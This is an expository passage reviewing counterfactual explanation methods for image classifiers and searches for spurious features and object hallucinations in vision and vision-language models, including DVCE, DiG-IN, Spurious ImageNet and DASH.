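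The more important question is which classifier the visible features come from. Augustin and colleagues tried cone angles from 1° to 50°. At 15° or less, the images often showed no features of the target class, while at 30° all of them did. They chose 30° rather than a larger angle to stay close to the classifier they wanted to explain. But the experiment also suggests that the features become visible because of the robust classifier's share of the direction. Replacing the robust classifier with either of two others changed the images no more than a new random seed did. This is only partly reassuring, since robust classifiers may have learned similar features for each class.

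Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested DVCE independently on seven classifiers. As a cheap substitute for human judges, they checked whether other classifiers also assigned the finished pictures to the target class. One of the seven had random weights, so it had learned nothing that DVCE could explain. The table gives percentages for three of the classifiers when the original and target classes were similar. The ranges cover the other trained classifiers used as judges.

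| Classifier explained | It assigns the target class itself | Others see the target class | Others see it without cone projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 66–76 | 65–76 |
| ConvNeXt (ordinary) | 95 | 28–54 | 1–20 |
| Untrained network | 0 | 14–23 | 0–4 |

Cone projection evidently works as intended, since without it hardly any other classifier recognises the target class in ConvNeXt's pictures. But the last row confirms the suspicion about the robust classifier. An untrained network's gradient contains no information about leopards or volcanoes, yet other classifiers recognised the target class in up to 23% of the pictures made with it. Almost all of this recognition disappears without cone projection, so the features came from the robust classifier.

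Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any picture that the classifier being explained does not assign to the target class. That would remove all the untrained network's pictures, but it would not show where the features in the remaining pictures come from.

The ConvNeXt row can be read in two ways. Väth and colleagues conclude that most ordinary classifiers rely on features that aren't decisive for the class. If so, the pictures are faithful and users should trust the classifier less. The pictures may also be partly adversarial, exploiting a weakness that reveals little about how the classifier usually decides. Agreement between classifiers can't show which reading is correct.

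### DiG-IN: searching the generator's inputs

DVCE needed a robust classifier and a diffusion model trained for each dataset, and many datasets have neither. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin and colleagues replaced both with Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose model that generates images from text descriptions.

With a suitable denoising procedure, Stable Diffusion always produces the same image from the same starting noise and text. The researchers can then compute how a small change to these inputs would affect any score that a classifier assigns to the image. DiG-IN adjusts the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text to make the score as high as possible. The encoding can differ at each denoising step and need not correspond to any words.

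To make a counterfactual, the method first has a language model caption the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach". It then searches for inputs with which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph. Next it replaces the original class name in the caption with the target, which gives "an image of a cat at the beach", and reuses internal maps from the reproduction to preserve the layout. The result is the starting point for 20 optimisation steps, which maximise

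log *p*(*t* | *x*) − *d*(*x*, *x̂*).

Here *p*(*t* | *x*) is the classifier's confidence in target class *t* for the new image *x*, and *d* measures how much the background of *x* differs from that of the original *x̂*. A segmentation model separates the object from the background. Larger objects can therefore change more than smaller ones, which a fixed l1 or l2 budget does not allow for.

This method no longer uses a robust classifier, but Augustin and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier combined with a diffusion model already has some resistance to adversarial attacks, because denoising removes part of the attack. They also average the loss over 16 randomly cropped, slightly noisy copies of the image. This is close to randomized smoothing, which also produces readable gradients.

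In the accompanying study, 30 participants compared DiG-IN with DVCE on up to 30 image pairs each. They preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of cases and DVCE in 18.1%, and had no preference in the rest. They rated 76.0% of the DiG-IN images as realistic, compared with 40.4% for DVCE, and saw meaningful features of the target class in 81.3% of the DiG-IN images and 63.7% of the DVCE images. The authors chose the pairs at random from more than 3,000 candidates but left out any in which either method had reached less than 80% confidence, so the results only cover cases where both methods succeeded.

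The three user studies measured whether participants liked the pictures and recognised the target class in them. A good image editor could do well on both without using the classifier. Participants never had to predict what the classifier would do with another image.

### Do the pictures still explain the classifier?

The 2020 paper and the sparse method deliberately avoided generators. Boreiko and colleagues wanted to show the classifier's behaviour "without the influence of an auxiliary model". DVCE does use a generator, but one that receives no class labels. The DVCE paper criticises a rival method for using a generator that has class information, which "should ideally come only from the classifier itself". Two years later, DiG-IN starts by prompting Stable Diffusion with the name of the target class. If that class is a cat, the starting picture may already contain a complete cat before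 the classifier has had any influence.

Augustin and colleagues reply that this edit is only an initialisation, and that the method then jointly optimises the classifier's confidence and the distance from the original. Their examples show that this second stage can matter a great deal. When they changed a Walker hound into a redbone, another breed of dog, the classifier's confidence in "redbone" was 0.00 after the edit and 0.99 after the optimisation. Using four classifiers on the same photograph also led to visibly different pictures. When the aim is to correct a misclassified photograph, the method cannot swap class names, because the caption already contains the correct one. The search then starts from a reproduction of the photograph and still finds meaningful changes.

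The reply doesn't establish which visible features the classifier needed. Since *d* counts only the background, nothing in the objective removes features that Stable Diffusion draws on the object but the classifier ignores. If Stable Diffusion adds whiskers in response to the word "cat", they can stay in the picture whether or not they affect the confidence. When the starting edit has low confidence, comparing it with the final picture may therefore reveal more about the classifier than comparing the final picture with the original. If the confidence is already high, the picture mainly shows that the classifier assigns Stable Diffusion's depiction to the target class. Väth's untrained network would be a useful test here too, because the starting edit would show the target class whatever the classifier had learned.

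The generator also limits what the method can find. Stable Diffusion did not associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel, so it drew a person, and the optimisation could not turn the person into a dog. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a classifier's weakness if it involves something Stable Diffusion cannot draw.

### Critics and successors

In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) object that such pictures change too many things at once. In their example, a recent method turns a jay into a bulbul by altering the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody can tell from the result which change mattered, and a viewer is likely to pick the one they expected. Their method lets the generator redraw only a chosen region, so whatever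 changed the decision must lie inside it. In one photograph of a cat, giving either the paws or the face a tiger's colouring was enough for the classifier to label the image "tiger".

For changes between zebras and sorrel horses, they report an FID of 8.0 against 33.1 for DVCE. The comparison unfairly favors their method, because its best version redraws only about a tenth of the picture and leaves the rest as a real photograph. The logical argument for the constraint is stronger, but it shows only that a change in the region was sufficient, not which feature within the region was responsible.

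A second criticism concerns realism. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that an ugly image that correctly shows what the classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that does not. They also point out that realistic images can be adversarial examples. A generator can rule out speckle, but a small, natural-looking change may still exploit a local quirk of the classifier that doesn't reflect how it decides elsewhere.

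Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), therefore trains a second network to imitate the classifier, using adversarial training among other things to make its gradients smoother. The search follows the second network's gradients and stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. Like DVCE, SCE relies on a robust helper, but DVCE's helper learned the classes independently, whereas SCE's learns from the classifier it helps to explain. Its features are therefore more likely to be that classifier's own, although smoothing may remove exactly the fragile features on which the original relies. Because a decision can depend on more than one feature, SCE also produces several counterfactuals per image and prevents each from repeating the changes of the last.

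SCE still needs a generator trained for each dataset. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) removes this requirement by using large pretrained generators unchanged, for images of up to 1024 × 1024 pixels, and keeps the adversarially trained imitator. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists DVCE with ten other methods and uses SCE for its own experiments.

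The successors disagree about what a counterfactual should reveal. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) penalise changes to spurious factors, meaning features that merely accompany a class. They accept that a classifier may rely on such factors, but consider changes to them uninformative. Bender and colleagues think a counterfactual must expose flaws such as a classifier's reliance on the background. Their criterion is better for checking a classifier before using it, because a method that holds the flowers around a bee fixed will hide the mistake of a classifier that recognises bees by those flowers.

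## Finding systematic errors in classifiers and vision-language models

A generated picture may contain features that the classifier didn't need for its prediction. This matters less if researchers use the picture only as a hint about a possible error and then look for real photographs that cause the same mistake. Anyone can check the mistake by running the classifier on those photographs, regardless of how the picture was generated. Augustin and his co-authors have used their methods to look for errors since 2022, first in ImageNet classifiers and later in vision-language models.

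### The watermark on green apples

Boreiko and colleagues found an early example with their sparse counterfactuals. A robust classifier had learned to associate the class "granny smith", a green apple, with watermarks, the faint lettering that photo agencies print across preview images. They traced this to a bias in the ImageNet training set. A classifier can use watermarks to predict a class if they are more common in that class's training photographs than in those of other classes.

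They also report that the finding transfers to other ImageNet classifiers, which matters because few people would use the robust one. A flaw in the training photographs can affect any classifier trained on them.

But counterfactuals are a slow way to search 1,000 classes for such flaws, because each one starts from a single photograph and target class, and a person has to notice that the result looks odd.

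### Searching all of ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched every class for spurious features, but only harmful ones, which are enough by themselves to make the classifier predict a class when the object is absent. Many other spurious features are harmless, and people also use context to become more confident about what they see.

The search takes a class score apart. The last layer of their network receives 2,048 numbers for each image, multiplies each by a weight for the class in question, and adds up the products. The researchers recorded these products for all training photographs of a class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most from photograph to photograph. They could then write the score of class *k* for an image *x* as

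*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σₗ *α*ₗ(*x*) + constant,

where *α*ₗ(*x*) is the contribution of component *l*. A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training photographs. For "hummingbird", one component corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training photographs. Another 15% show part of a feeder.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and searched within an l2 distance of 30 for the image with the largest *α*ₗ. The grey image contains no objects, so anything that appears comes from the classifier. For the feeder component, the resulting image shows a feeder but no hummingbird. If the classifier is also highly confident that such an image is a hummingbird, the feature is probably harmful.

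This step requires a robust classifier, because the same search on an ordinary one would produce only noise. The components themselves can be computed for any network, and the training photographs with the largest *α*ₗ suggest what each one represents. But those photographs usually show the bird as well as the feeder, so they cannot show whether the feeder alone is enough.

For each class, the researchers visualised the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose pictures had the highest confidence. A machine learning researcher then looked at each picture beside the five training photographs with the largest *α*ₗ, with heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly marked areas outside the class object. Labelling took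 about 45 seconds a class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The labeller marked 337 components, and after a second person objected to some, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

### From a grey image to real photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for photographs that contained the feature but not the class. They sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages by *α*ₗ and examined the top 625 that the robust classifier assigned to the class. They kept a photograph only if three ordinary classifiers made the same mistake. For the classes they illustrate, this left between 77 photographs ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car", for which the feature is graffiti). OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so many of the photographs kept for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead, and the researchers added feeder photographs from Flickr.

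The same errors also occur in ordinary classifiers because they come mainly from the choice of training photographs. In ImageNet's training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in the class "hummingbird". Training therefore does not penalize a classifier for treating the feeder as part of the bird, whether or not the classifier is robust.

Such an error may not lower test accuracy either, since a feeder without a bird belongs to no ImageNet class and is unlikely to be in the test set. But some features also cause classifiers to mislabel images of other ImageNet classes. All four classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Jets of water are more common in training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains, and the classifiers mistake many fountains for fireboats.

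### How much do current classifiers rely on these features?

The researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 of the features and published them as a benchmark, Spurious ImageNet. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature without the class, and at least two of the four classifiers had to misclassify it. The benchmark scores classifiers by AUC, which for "hummingbird" is how often a classifier gives a higher hummingbird probability to a test photograph of a hummingbird than to a photograph with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignores the features should score 100%.

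The table gives percentages, with the AUC averaged over the 100 classes. SpuFix is the researchers' correction.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 used in the search | 57.4 | 63.0 | 76.3 |
| Another robust ResNet50 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 76.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |
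| BEiT-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 88.6 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

The two robust classifiers do worst. The first scores badly partly because the benchmark uses the photographs that most strongly activate its own components. The second was not used to select the photographs, but it scores almost as badly. It is also much less accurate than the other networks in the table, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training causes the problem. Still, a classifier can evidently resist tiny changes to an image and depend heavily on bird feeders, which are large and clearly visible.

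Broader training data reduces the reliance on spurious features. ImageNet-21k is larger and has many more classes, including separate ones for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network can learn that these are not hummingbirds, flagpoles or koalas. Pretraining on it raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 80.3% to 91.0%. Classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" were still strongly affected, and models trained on even larger web collections did no better.

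SpuFix needs no retraining. It subtracts the positive contribution of each known spurious component from the class score:

*f*ₖ(*x*) − Σₗ max(*α*ₗ(*x*), 0),

where the sum covers only the components that the labellers marked. To correct a different classifier, the researchers look in its last layer for the direction that varies most closely with *α*ₗ over the class's training photographs. No one has to label anything again.

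SpuFix raised the first robust classifier's AUC by 13.3 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the correct answers the classifier lost had relied on spurious features, for example in a test photograph of the class "puck" where no puck was visible. Stronger classifiers gained less AUC, often under one point, but their accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. SpuFix corrects only for spurious features that people have already found.

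### Images on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN, the method that searches through Stable Diffusion's inputs, can also look for errors, without a robust classifier or a list of components. Augustin and colleagues take two classifiers *f* and *g* and a class *y*, start from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, and maximise

*p*_f(*y* | *x*) − *p*_g(*y* | *x*),

the difference between the two classifiers' confidence in *y*. The resulting picture persuades one of them and not the other. With a robust classifier as *f* and an ordinary one as *g*, the objects kept their shape but took on smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. This agrees with earlier evidence that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on shape and less on texture.

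The clearest errors came from CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common space. In zero-shot use, CLIP picks the class whose name is closest to the image, without any training on the ImageNet classes. The researchers compared it with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. For "waffle iron", the search produced waffles, which CLIP classified as the appliance. For "steel arch bridge", it produced stone arch bridges, which belong to another ImageNet class, "viaduct". CLIP also classified a metal spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", and an image of the words "space bar" against a background of stars as the keyboard key.

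The pattern suggested that CLIP was responding to parts of a class name, or to its words in the wrong combination. To test this, the researchers searched LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, with phrases such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table", and the real images they found caused the same errors. This shows that the errors are not artefacts of Stable Diffusion, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose the search phrases to provoke them.

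Disagreement between two classifiers is only useful when the second one gets the image right. All four classifiers in the previous study mistook feeders for hummingbirds, so comparing any two of them would probably have missed the error. Two classifiers can also disagree when both are wrong. When the researchers compared ConvNeXt with a vision transformer, they obtained images of empty wine glasses that one labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine", and they count both labels as wrong.

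### DASH: objects that are not there

A vision-language model can answer questions about almost any object, so there is no fixed list of classes to work through. DASH applies the idea of disagreement to such models, with an object detector in place of the second classifier. It looks for false-positive hallucinations, answers that an object is in an image when it is not:

1. For a chosen object, the search adjusts an image generator's inputs until the model is likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it can see the object, while the detector gives the object a low score. Without the detector, the search could succeed simply by drawing the object.
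2. The generated image serves as a query for similar real images on the web.
3. Real images stay in the results if the model again answers "yes" and the detector again finds no such object.
4. An algorithm groups similar images into clusters. A cluster shows that the model makes the same mistake on a whole type of scene, so it is more than a single unlucky answer.

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT for 380 objects. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 images, or about 17 clusters of 50 images per model-object pair.

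These numbers depend on the detector, which can miss objects. Some of the 950,000 images may therefore contain the object, in which case the model was right to answer "yes".

Augustin and colleagues built the benchmark DASH-B to test other models. It has 2,682 images for 70 objects. Half of the images contain the object in question, and the other half, which come from DASH, do not. The table shows the scores, in percent, of five of the 18 models on the project's leaderboard.

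| Model | Accuracy | Correct "no" when the object is absent | Correct "yes" when it is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.3 | 77.0 | 95.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 77.5 | 57.3 | 97.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 74.1 | 50.3 | 97.8 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 68.9 | 40.9 | 96.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna | 53.7 | 10.4 | 96.9 |

A model that always answered "yes" would score 50%, and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna comes close to doing so. Its low score is partly due to how the images were chosen, since they came from a search for errors in PaliGemma and the LLaVA-NeXT family, and LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT. The other models' errors are better evidence that the hallucinations transfer. GPT-4o mini, the best on the leaderboard, still said the object was present in 23% of the images that did not contain it. Larger models were not reliably better, as the 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 did worse than the 26-billion-parameter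 version.

Newer models do not necessarily do better on DASH-B. *FINER* (2026) reports accuracies of 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 68.3% for InternVL-3.5-8B and 55.8% for InternVL-3.5-14B. InternVL-3.5-14B had the worst DASH-B score of the five untuned models compared, but the best score, 89.5%, on POPE, an older hallucination test. POPE draws its images from one standard collection, MSCOCO, so a good score there is little evidence of how a model handles images that a search has picked for being misleading.

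All of these are fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* tests 29 models, including the larger commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds failures in both. But it tests whether models can keep track of objects across several images, which is a different task from DASH-B's. Neither work could test the models released in the second half of 2026.

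### Training on the errors

The images that DASH finds can also serve as training data. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on images that had caused it to make errors, and report that this reduced its object hallucinations.

*FINER* trains a model, without DASH images, to prefer correct answers when a question contains one false detail, such as the wrong colour of a dog's fur. DASH-B accuracy rose by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 6.2 and 5.5 for the two InternVL models, but fell by 0.6 for an older LLaVA model. Developers can therefore reduce some of the tendency to answer "yes" without first finding the scenes that trigger it.

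### What a search can miss

A photograph on which a model fails proves that the error exists, but a search that finds no such photograph is much weaker evidence that the model has no error, because the error may lie outside the range the search could cover. For the same reason, a failed adversarial attack does not prove that a classifier is robust.

DASH can find an error only if its generator can draw a misleading scene and its web collection contains similar ones. If the detector makes the same mistake as the model and reports an object that is not there, DASH discards the image and misses the error. DASH also does not look for objects that a model overlooks, and the high "yes" scores in DASH-B come from images that nobody selected for objects that are easy to overlook. A hospital that wanted to audit a model for X-rays would need a generator, a detector and an image collection suited to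 X-rays.

DASH deliberately collects images that cause mistakes, so the number of errors it finds is not an error rate. A cluster of 50 similar images does not measure how often a user would upload such an image. A model with fewer clusters may be more reliable, or its errors may be harder for DASH to find.

Before Neuhaus and colleagues, researchers building the Salient ImageNet dataset had searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features by examining individual neurons in a robust classifier. They used looser criteria than Neuhaus and colleagues and listed 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but missed the hummingbird's feeder, the freight car's graffiti and the koala's eucalyptus. Neuhaus and colleagues tested the same classifier and found that it relied on all three.
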